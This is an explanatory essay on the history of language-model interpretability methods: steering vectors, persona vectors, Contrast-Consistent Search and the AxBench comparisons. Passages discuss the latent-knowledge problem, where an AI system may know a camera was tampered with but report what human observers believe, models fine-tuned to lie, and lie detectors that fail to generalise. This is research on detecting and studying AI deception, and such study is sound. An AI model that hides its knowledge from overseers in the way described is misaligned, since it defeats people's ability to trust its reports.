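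Turner and colleagues were open about how they chose their examples. For most demonstrations, they generated three completions and showed the best. For the opening example, they chose from 30 to get a striking change without swearing, and they used the "Love" vector because it gave especially good results. They dropped one of twelve planned demonstrations because its first three completions were unimpressive. However, they fixed the text-generation settings before they began. They later asked an outside researcher, who did not know those settings, to find the best settings for the unsteered model, and all their demonstrations still worked under the new settings.

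The examples therefore fairly show what the method can do with some searching, but they don't reliably indicate how often a new pair of prompts will work. Later tests lowered expectations further. The 2025 version of the paper by Turner and colleagues withdraws an earlier claim to the best results on reducing toxic text and changing sentiment.

### Precursors

Every ingredient of activation addition was in print by 2017. The subtraction goes back to Mikolov and colleagues' arithmetic with word vectors in 2013.

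Researchers working on image generators were the first to use such differences to control a network's output. Larsen and colleagues (2015) trained a network that compresses a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and rebuilds the face from it. They averaged the lists for faces with some attribute, such as glasses, and subtracted the average for faces without it. Adding the result to another face's list put glasses on that face. White (2016) made a "smile vector" in the same way and found that adding it also made a face less masculine unless the two groups of faces had the same balance of men and women. Any property that differs between the two groups ends up in the vector, whether the groups are made of faces or prompts.

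In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea of control to language. They trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they held this unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, it wrote positive or negative reviews. Activation addition adds a vector instead of setting one unit's value, but a single unit is also a direction, and the two methods had the same aim. Gabriel Goh's work on "thought vectors", also from 2017, extracted directions automatically from networks for images and text. One direction controlled whether a generated sentence described one aeroplane or a group of them. Goh was puzzled that the method worked, as Turner's team was six years later.

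Plug and Play Language Models (2019), by Dathathri and colleagues, steered GPT-2 with a second, much smaller model that scores text for a property, such as positive sentiment or the presence of certain words. Before each new token, the system calculates how to alter GPT-2's stored activations to raise the score, and makes that change. This works, but the change must be recalculated for every token, which takes several backward passes each time.

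Subramani and colleagues (2022) came closest to steering with difference vectors. They chose a sentence, started with a random vector, and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it to the activations made the smallest GPT-2 produce that sentence. They called the result a steering vector. They then used arithmetic on these vectors to turn negative sentences into positive ones. The only remaining step was to take the vectors directly from the model's activations on ordinary prompts instead of using gradient descent.

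### From a maze to GPT-2

Turner's team arrived at its method through an unrelated project on a network that steers a mouse through mazes, not by simplifying Subramani's method. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes this network, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained by another group. During training, the mouse's reward was a piece of cheese that always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. The team wanted to know how the network represented these goals.

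Turner's first idea, in January 2023, was inspired by research on "truth vectors". He ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it, about halfway through the network. Subtracting this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Adding the vector had very little effect. The vector usually didn't work in other mazes unless their cheese was in nearly the same place, which suggests that it mainly hid the cheese at one spot.

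Turner recorded his expectations as he went. After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he estimated a 60% chance that the same arithmetic could change a language model's values quickly and without training. In early March he lowered this to 35% because his attempts to find other vectors in the maze had failed. Five days later he raised it to 65%, after seeing further results and reading some related work.

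A teammate objected that if the idea were right, the maze should contain more than one such vector. Turner agreed that he would be much more pessimistic if he could not find another within a day. He thought for five minutes, and his first idea, which he gave a 30% chance of working, succeeded. He compared a maze with a version that had an extra path to the top-right corner, and adding the difference drew the mouse there. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

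The five-minute figure is a little misleading, because Turner had failed at the same task in January. His second attempt, in March, was quick because it followed weeks of looking at mazes. By then he understood the network better, and his teammate Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the corner when it could get closer to it.

The effect also appeared in other networks. Turner had deliberately avoided looking at 14 others from the same source, which differed in where the cheese was placed during training. He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though one case was ambiguous. Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of 32,768 activations, although it was hard to send the mouse to some parts of the maze.

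By the time Turner published the corner vector, the team had begun testing GPT-2, and he invited readers to predict the results. The move from a small maze network to a language model took roughly two months. GPT-2-XL was the third language model the team tried. Turner and colleagues explain that with the small and medium versions of GPT-2, they could not tell whether the method or the model was failing, so a researcher who had tried only a small model might well have given up.

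### What the work cost

Turner and colleagues report that several of their striking results came in Turner's first hour of using the technique on language models. They ran the experiments on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In one side experiment, Turner thought adding only part of the wedding vector had a 75% chance of failing, but he tried it anyway because it took little effort. The completions became steadily more about weddings as he included more of the vector.

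Turning this into a paper took far longer. Gavin Leech, who joined after the original post and wrote most of the text, lists 190 "contribution hours" on his website for the paper by Turner and colleagues. He does not explain the figure, which may include the revisions up to 2025. Leech also designed new experiments and reviewed earlier research, so not all of his hours went into writing. Since he was one of six original authors, and others wrote the code and ran the first round of experiments, the whole project must have taken several hundred hours. The first clear sign of success came near the start of that work.

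The French vector shows how quickly an outsider could contribute. The team had tried for about an hour to make one, without success. Using very little code, a reader then made a series of sentences that switched from English to French at different points and built a combined vector from them. With this vector, the smallest GPT-2 started writing something like French in the middle of an English text.

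But the reader had not fully solved the problem. The output was nonsense made of French-looking words. The smallest GPT-2 cannot really write French, and drifts into Spanish even when the prompt is in French. The vector was also the sum of 56 separate additions. Turner found that it had a similar effect on GPT-2-XL, but only at a strength where it made up over 90% of the activations it was added to, so it was probably overwriting the prompt. He concluded that nobody had yet shown a model switching to fluent French and still making sense.

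### The dispute over novelty

An early commenter on the May 2023 post called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, was less impressed and asked for a fuller account of related work, particularly a comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a paper from December 2022. The method in that paper subtracts a model's weights before extra training from its weights afterwards, then adds the difference to a model's weights to change what it does. Hendrycks also asked what it would imply about the alignment community if the two ideas were similar and it had noticed the one on its own forum rather than the earlier one.

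Because of the post's formatting, Hendrycks mistakenly thought that its survey of related work covered only two papers, when it covered 14. But Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, took up the main point. He wrote that researchers had studied activation vectors in image networks at length, and that others had changed language models' activations along directions found by probes. He saw all of this as variations on one idea. He thought the team had adapted "some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested it, and that the post could mislead readers by presenting the work as a new way to interact with language models.

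Turner answered that the team had never claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations. Their post said they were not the first and cited Subramani and colleagues. The team claimed to be the first to do this without using optimisation to find the vectors. Task arithmetic requires training for every change, whereas a new pair of prompts takes seconds to test.

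Steinhardt answered this too, arguing that taking a simple average is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. For a linear probe that starts by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, the first step points in exactly the same direction as the difference of averages if there are equal numbers of true and false statements. In the earlier example, the two true statements have activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 2). The first step moves the weights w in proportion to the average of (label − 0.5) × h, where h is a statement's activation and the label is 1 for true and 0 for false. That average is (0.5, 0), which points the same way as the difference of averages, (2, 0).

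The argument does not cover the method closest to Turner's, in which Subramani and colleagues adjusted a vector to make the model produce a given sentence. Each adjustment depended on everything the later layers do, so the first one need not lie along the difference between two prompts. Whether plain subtraction would work in a language model therefore remained an open question until Turner's team answered it.

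Hendrycks and Steinhardt have the better case on the history. The general idea was familiar in a neighbouring field, and language researchers had already used a version that required optimisation. Turner was right that removing the optimisation was new and useful, because an attempt then took a few seconds instead of a training run. If both are right, people had the idea of steering early but were late to try its simplest form.

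### The steering lag

How long the lag was depends on which of the earlier experiments counts as the first trial.

| What counts as the first trial | Date | Lag from GPT-2-XL's release |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference between two prompts' activations | May 2023 | 42 months |
| Adding any fixed vector to a language model's activations (Subramani and colleagues) | May 2022 | 30 months |
| Changing GPT-2's activations by any means (Plug and Play Language Models) | December 2019 | 1 month |
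| Controlling any language model through its internal state (Radford and colleagues) | April 2017 | None |

The lag is 42 months if only the same calculation counts, as with the other techniques. That is slightly too long, because the team had started on GPT-2 some weeks before it published. It could also be too short, because OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 in February 2019, and both Subramani's method and the reader's French vector had some effect on that model. But Turner's team could not get clear results from it, so November 2019 is the safer starting date.

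Everything the method needed was available during those years. GPT-2-XL's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, which fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card of the time. Turner's team used TransformerLens, a software library from 2022 that makes it easy to record and edit activations. The library wasn't essential, since Dathathri and colleagues had edited GPT-2's activations without it in 2019.

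Many people probably expected the trial to fail, or would have if they had thought of it. A network learns to process the activations that its earlier layers produce, and adding a vector several times as long as those activations takes them far outside their usual range. Adding numbers to values in memory halfway through a run would break most computer programs. Turner could not explain why the maze vectors didn't break the network, and for several days in March he thought it more likely than not that the results with language models would disappoint him. Researchers who did want to change activations may also have used gradient descent out of habit, since it was their standard tool and gave good results.

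The image research of 2015 and 2016 should have made people somewhat more hopeful that difference vectors would work in language models. Larsen's network had learned to rebuild faces from a compact list of numbers, and its training encouraged similar lists to produce similar faces, but nobody had trained GPT-2 to tolerate changes to its activations. The 42-month delay therefore looks less like an oversight than the method's simplicity suggests, although at any point someone could have found out in an afternoon whether it worked.

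### From single pairs to persona vectors

*Inference-Time Intervention* appeared in June 2023, less than a month after the GPT-2 post. Kenneth Li, who had led the original Othello-GPT study, developed it with colleagues independently of Turner's team. It aims at truthfulness and works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head to see which ones separated true answers from false. They then shifted the activations of the best heads along a truth direction each time the model produced a token:

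x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is a head's output, θ is the direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. The best direction in their tests was the average activation for answers labelled true minus the average for those labelled false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the score of a chat model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. Turner and colleagues point out that this method needs dozens to hundreds of labelled examples, whereas activation addition can work with two prompts.

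However, more examples give a more reliable vector. Any two prompts differ in unintended ways, such as wording and length, and subtraction keeps these differences along with the intended one. If one pair gives (2, −1) and another gives (2, 1), the average is (2, 0), so whatever the second number represents cancels out. The GPT-2 post listed averaging among the obvious improvements the team had not yet tried.

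Rimsky and colleagues, including Turner, tried it that December in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. For each behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request, they collected hundreds of multiple-choice questions with two possible answers. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter, and saved the activations at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

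v = (1/N) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

The two runs of a question share every word except the final letter. Answer A shows the behaviour in some questions and answer B in others, so the difference between the letters largely cancels in the average. Rimsky and colleagues then added v at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 chat models, this raised or lowered the frequency of most of the behaviours in multiple-choice answers and also affected free text. White's warning about smiles still applies, because v will also contain length or cheerfulness if the flattering answers are longer or more cheerful.

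Writing hundreds of contrasting examples takes work, so *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, automated it with a language model. A person supplies the name of a character trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and a short description. A language model then writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another language model checks which answers show the trait. The persona vector is the average of the activations over the answers that show the trait, minus the average over those that do not.

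Chen and colleagues also projected a model's activations onto these vectors before it answered, which helped them predict how strongly the answer would show the trait. Projections also helped them find training examples that would push a model towards the trait. Subtracting a vector after training reduced the trait, but at high strengths it also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the vector already pushed the activations towards the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to produce it. The resulting model showed less of the trait and kept more of its general ability.

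## Truth directions from contrast pairs, without labels

A supervised truth probe needs statements that people have labeled true or false. People can easily label statements about capital cities, but they can't label answers to questions beyond human knowledge, where they would most like to check a model. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from December 2022, looks for a truth direction without labels.

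In this literature, a model's "knowledge" means information about the world that is stored in its weights and helps it predict text. The model's output may differ from what it knows. A model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may give false answers whose errors the raters can't detect.

### The problem of latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that people watching the screen still see a diamond. The system may have worked out what happened, since it has to predict the effect of the tampering.

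One could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions about the vault, on cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters would fit that training data. One would put the system's internal information into plain answers, and the other would predict what a person watching the screen would say. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and in those cases the training labels are wrong too.

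Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a solution that would hold up in the worst case. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues instead looked for methods that work on existing models. Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022), that human feedback stops working once a model knows more than its raters. He reasoned that a method without labels treats easy and hard questions alike, so its success on questions people can check is at least some evidence that it works on those they can't.

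Burns and colleagues used logical consistency instead of labels. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, so a truth direction has to give them opposite values.

### How CCS works

The method has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair. One of the two is true, and the researcher need not know which.
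2. Run the model on both and save the activations at the last token, h₊ for "Yes" and h₋ for "No".
3. Normalise each group separately by subtracting the average h₊ from every h₊ and the average h₋ from every h₋.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each result into a probability of being true, p₊ or p₋. Choose its weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

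loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The third step is there because the most obvious difference between the two groups is the final word. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 4 after "Yes" and 0 after "No". A question whose answer is yes gives (1, 4) and (−1, 0), and one whose answer is no gives (−1, 4) and (1, 0). A probe that uses only the second activation can classify every "Yes" statement as true and every "No" statement as false. Its loss would be almost zero, even though its answer to every question would be yes.

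With one question of each kind, the group averages are (0, 4) and (0, 0). Subtracting each group's average from its statements leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the first question and (−1, 0) and (1, 0) for the second, so the statements now differ only in whether they are true.

This works neatly because half the answers are yes. If all the answers were yes, the averages would be (1, 4) and (−1, 0), and subtracting them would remove truth as well. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. A forum post in August 2023 reported that CCS does worse on unbalanced questions.

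The first term of the loss measures consistency. If p₊ = 0.8, then p₋ should be 0.2. A probe that gives 0.3 instead is off by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss. The second term adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
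| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first term alone, a probe could score perfectly by outputting 0.5 for every statement. The second term penalises this by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. The first term is still needed, because a probe trained only on the second could classify both statements as false.

To answer a question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. In the first row that gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is yes.

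The last two rows have the same loss and opposite answers, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept whichever scored higher, which again requires labels. They also described a way to identify the groups without labels, but did not use it in their experiments. Two statements from different groups have opposite truth values, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group CCS puts it in is the false one.

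### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They took 1,000 examples from each, or 500 from the smallest, and fitted the probes on 60% of them. They turned every task into a choice between two answers and worded each task in about nine ways.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two other methods. The first asked the model directly and took the answer it assigned a higher probability, after adjusting the cut-off so that each answer came up half the time. The second was a linear probe trained with labels, which the paper treated as a ceiling.

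| Model | Released | Asking directly | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| T5 | October 2019 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | May 2020 | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| DeBERTa | early 2021 | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T0 | October 2021 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

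CCS beat asking the model directly by 4 points on average, closing about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and the labelled probe. This average leaves out T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. T5 alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain. On three of the other four models, CCS and asking directly were within about 2 points of each other.

The rule for choosing between the two readings also raised CCS's scores. Under this rule, a probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions would score about 52%, and one that was wrong 60% of the time would score 60%. A reviewer commenting on Burns's post thought that a fairer comparison would noticeably lower the headline figures but not change the general result.

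Other tests make it less likely that CCS had only found quirks of each dataset. Probes fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes fitted on each dataset separately. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as direct questions were. In one test, Burns and colleagues set DeBERTa up so that its output should be a poor guide to the answer. CCS still classified 93.7% of product reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% when they used the output.

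The test closest to the vault problem used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of each question, such as that US life expectancy is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that the models would imitate the errors while still encoding the right answers. The prompts had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

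The misleading prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than made it give answers that contradicted its internal knowledge, since Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect. However, several answers in the misleading prefix were numbers, and many of UnifiedQA's most likely next words then became numbers too, which Burns and colleagues take as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS held up on the encoder's activations, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's. This is a useful finding because the encoder had kept information about the right answer that the output no longer reflected, but the experiment didn't give the model a reason to lie.

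### The main component of the pair differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that needed no custom loss function. After normalising, they subtracted h₋ from h₊ for each question and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. In the two-number example, the differences are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so this direction lies along the first number, which represents truth. Questions whose differences project positively onto it get one answer, and the rest get the other.

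This method averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, and did better than CCS on RoBERTa. Both methods classify a question by the sign of the projection of its difference vector, h₊ − h₋, onto a direction, and they differ only in how they choose that direction. In CCS, the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is above one half exactly when p₊ is larger than p₋. For a linear probe with weights w, this happens when w · h₊ is larger than w · h₋, which means that h₊ − h₋ has a positive projection onto w.

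In May 2023, Scott Emmons calculated from the paper's own figures that the simple method was 97–98% as effective as CCS. He concluded that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later compared the two methods question by question and found that their answers agreed more often than those of two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

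The simple method has a clear precursor from 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in word vectors. They took the differences between the vectors in ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation. They called it the gender direction and used it to remove stereotyped associations from other words. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say that their method, unlike the earlier one, needs no labels.

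That difference is small, because reversing a pair only flips the sign of its difference vector, say from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). Both vectors lie on the same line, so the main component stays the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues could have randomly swapped the order within each pair, such as "she" and "he", and found the same gender direction. They needed people to pick words that differ in gender, whereas a short script can make pairs from yes-no questions, because one of the two answers must be right. The calculation was therefore six years old, and the new idea was that such pairs would isolate truth.

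### What else satisfies the loss

Many properties besides truth switch when "Yes" becomes "No". Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe that tracks one of these properties can have as low a loss as a probe that tracks truth. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way, such as by whether they have an even or odd number of letters. A probe that gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 to one group, and the reverse to the other, has a loss of zero.

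A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. It takes a probe and, for any chosen set of questions, replaces both probabilities with one minus their value. A pair of 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer from yes to no. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second falls from 0.09 to 0.04, but only because the original loss is slightly biased toward low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias, and with the corrected loss the original and altered probes score the same.

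The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can use only what the activations encode along a direction, and anything that both statements in a pair share should cancel in the difference. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They fitted each method 50 times from different random starting points.

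In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, using the same word for both statements in a pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). The principal component method now mostly sorted prompts by the extra word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The word did not cancel out, so the way Chinchilla encoded the difference between "positive" and "negative" must have depended on the word that followed.

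Nobody would write such prompts by accident, so the next experiment instead included a character's opinion, Alice's, on whether the review was positive. The unsupervised methods learned to predict her opinion. But the prompt also described her as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and it ended with "I think it is", so agreeing with Alice was arguably the right way to continue the text. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. T5-FLAN, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her view several times.

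A subtler version included no opinion about the text in question. Alice answered example questions about topics correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on everything else. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

In the last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompt wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without planting any distracting feature. Accuracy on Chinchilla was higher with the two wordings that asked for literal answers, one of which also had a fictional professor give them. This is probably the most troubling result for practical use, since somebody without labels could not tell which wording had worked. Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments,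 so the activations still contained information about the right answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's supervised classifier. In a summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they report that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways" on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. CCS, which relies on pairing statements with their negations, sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, possibly because normalising had not fully removed the difference between positive and negative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency could never be enough to identify truth, because other properties, such as what most people believe, are also roughly consistent across negations.

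### How many truth-like directions there are

Burns had expected part of this. He wrote in his post that a future model would probably encode what a person would say as well as what is true, and that CCS might find either. But he thought there would be only a few such directions, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. He usually imagined between two and eight candidates, and thought even a thousand would make little difference.

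Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs is fairly consistent. A commenter under Burns's post gave a more extreme example, in which a model stores each fact in a separate activation, as 1 for the true version and −1 for the false one. Any list of 1s and −1s, with one entry per fact, is then a direction that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. There are 1,024 such directions for ten facts and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The commenter doubted that real models store facts this way, but expected them to store facts in groups, such as those that only one political party accepts. The same argument applies to groups.

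Fabien Roger showed in March 2023 that several different probes can combine a low CCS loss with high accuracy, so there is no single answer. He also scored random, untrained probes by the same rules as CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted this as the baseline that any such method should beat.

Burns suggested a way to choose among the candidates and credits the idea to Beth Barnes. On a question that no human can answer, the direction for "what a person would say" should give a probability near one half, whereas the direction for the model's own view should give one near zero or one. One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when something has deceived them. The vault is such a case, since the people watching the screen are sure they can see a diamond.

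### Unsupervised elicitation after CCS

Later researchers still aimed to do without labels but moved away from directions in activation space. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that looks for a complete set of labels that fit together. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every example, and a program resolves contradictions in favour of the more probable labels. The program then splits the examples into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts, uses that copy to relabel the part, and resolves contradictions again. It repeats this for several rounds so that each label becomes easier to predict from the rest.

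The two requirements depend on each other, much like the two terms of the CCS loss. Labeling every answer "correct" would make each label easy to predict, but contradictory answers rule this out because they can't both be correct.

The method takes far more compute than fitting a probe because, with five parts and three rounds, it trains the model 18 times. It also uses the model's outputs. Burns had avoided these because they mostly predict what a person would say, which he considered unreliable.

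The results are stronger than those of CCS. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others, including debate between models, have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. To explain this, the paper proposes that favouring coherent answers prevents the model from overfitting to a small labelled sample. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's outputs across different contexts, and treats a coherent set of answers as one with a short description, given what the model learned from its original training text. The paper calls the whole process semi-supervised because the search for coherent answers uses no labels but the full training pipeline does.

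Short descriptions may not solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found. If every prompt states Alice's opinion, labels that match her opinion are coherent and very easy to predict. Researchers can also show that a method matches correct labels only on questions where correct labels exist. The vault problem therefore remains unsolved, as it does for any method tested this way.

Directly asking a model whether a statement is true has also become harder to beat. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models it had fine-tuned to lie, when asked whether their own statements were truthful, ranked a truthful statement above a lie 82% of the time on average. Anthropic's best detector, another model with extra training in honesty, reached 88%.

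### Dating the lag

On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than asking the model directly, so T5, from October 2019, is the first model in the table on which it clearly worked. That makes the lag 38 months. The date is the same for the principal component method, which scored 68.3% on T5.

| First model counted as good enough | Lag to December 2022 |
|---|---|
| T5 | 38 months |
| UnifiedQA | 31 months |
| GPT-J | 18 months |

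Hardware would have been an inconvenience in 2019, but not a serious obstacle. This T5 has 11 billion parameters, but Burns and colleagues used only activations from the encoder, which has a little under half of the parameters. The encoder takes up about 20 gigabytes, which would have fit on a large data-centre graphics card of the time. The datasets were public, and most were older than the model.

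The labelled probes in the same experiments reached 78.1% accuracy on GPT-J and 84.6% on T5. This suggests that the lag for supervised truth probes, which was between seven months and about three years, was nearer the longer end of that range. The evidence is limited because these probes were fitted and tested on the same kind of question, whereas Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on topics that were not in its training data. For a film review, the probes had to detect "truth" only in the sense of whether the word "positive" suited the text.

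### Burns's explanation of the delay

In Burns's view, nobody had seriously considered unsupervised methods in alignment because people doubted that the problem was tractable. He wrote that getting a model to be truthful with no human supervision "naively seems kind of impossible".

Some of the reactions support Burns. The reviewer who commented on his post had expected CCS to fail, recalled that many others were surprised when it worked, and gave Burns credit for running experiments while people around him were sceptical. But another commenter thought Burns had mischaracterised the doubters. This commenter argued that unsupervised methods work if a model represents truth simply enough, and that supervised methods need much the same assumption. Someone could therefore expect CCS to work and still see no great advantage in it.

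At least two groups outside alignment also had the idea of using consistency in 2022. Burns and colleagues cite their papers, which used consistency between a model's answers to improve them without labels. Both papers worked with the model's outputs instead of its activations.

In a January 2023 interview, Burns put more weight on where people were working. He said much of the alignment community was trying to improve human supervision with help from AI, through schemes such as debate. He thought that approach had a reasonable chance, but there "just aren't that many agendas right now", and he wanted more people to think about the problem from scratch. This is compatible with his first explanation, since a small field has less time to spend on things that look impossible. The problem had also been given a name and a standard statement only a year earlier, although anyone could have run the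 experiment before that.

Burns's account makes the lag look less like an oversight, because the method was hard to get working. He thought about the problem for some time and became convinced that a method like this should be possible, but when he tried it, there were "no signs of life" for a while. He explained that several details have to be right before any signal appears. The first version that worked used principal components, and it worked only sometimes. While making it more reliable, he noticed that a good direction was often one of the top two components, but not always the first. The consistency loss that gave CCS its name came last, after more experiments.

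Fitting a CCS probe takes minutes, but finding out that it could work took a persistent researcher many attempts, whereas several of the striking steering results came in the first hour. Burns found the method less consistent on models that write text from left to right, like the GPT series, and its accuracy was only 61.7% even on GPT-J. Someone who had the right idea in 2020 and spent an afternoon testing it on GPT-2-XL would most likely have concluded that it was wrong.

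## How the simple methods compare with costlier ones

The loss from a discovery lag depends on how useful the late method was, which depends partly on whether something else could have done the same job. Waiting three years for a technique that a well-written prompt can replace is a small loss. Since 2025, several groups have compared probes and steering vectors with more resource-intensive methods, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described probes they built to monitor real traffic.

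### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, measures how well each method can detect a concept in a text (reading) and how well it can make a model bring the concept into its answers (steering). It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. Language models wrote the examples, which cost less than a cent per concept.

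The sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the more resource-intensive methods, is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a list of many thousands. Training it requires no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction, known as a latent, stands for, usually by having a language model describe the texts in which it is active.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting, where a language model writes an instruction that goes before the user's, and finetuning, which means training the model further on the examples. They added a new method of their own, ReFT-r1, which uses gradient descent to find a single direction that both detects the concept and makes the model write about it.

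The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three separate marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which a low mark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any mark of 0 makes the overall score zero.

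| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (LoReFT, the best variant) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

In AxBench, subtracting one average activation from another detected concepts as well as any other method, but a classifier that only counted the words in a text, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. The words alone were therefore enough to identify most of the concepts, even though some test texts used a related word in a different sense. The results give little idea of how much activations would improve detection when the words reveal nothing, as with a well-told lie.

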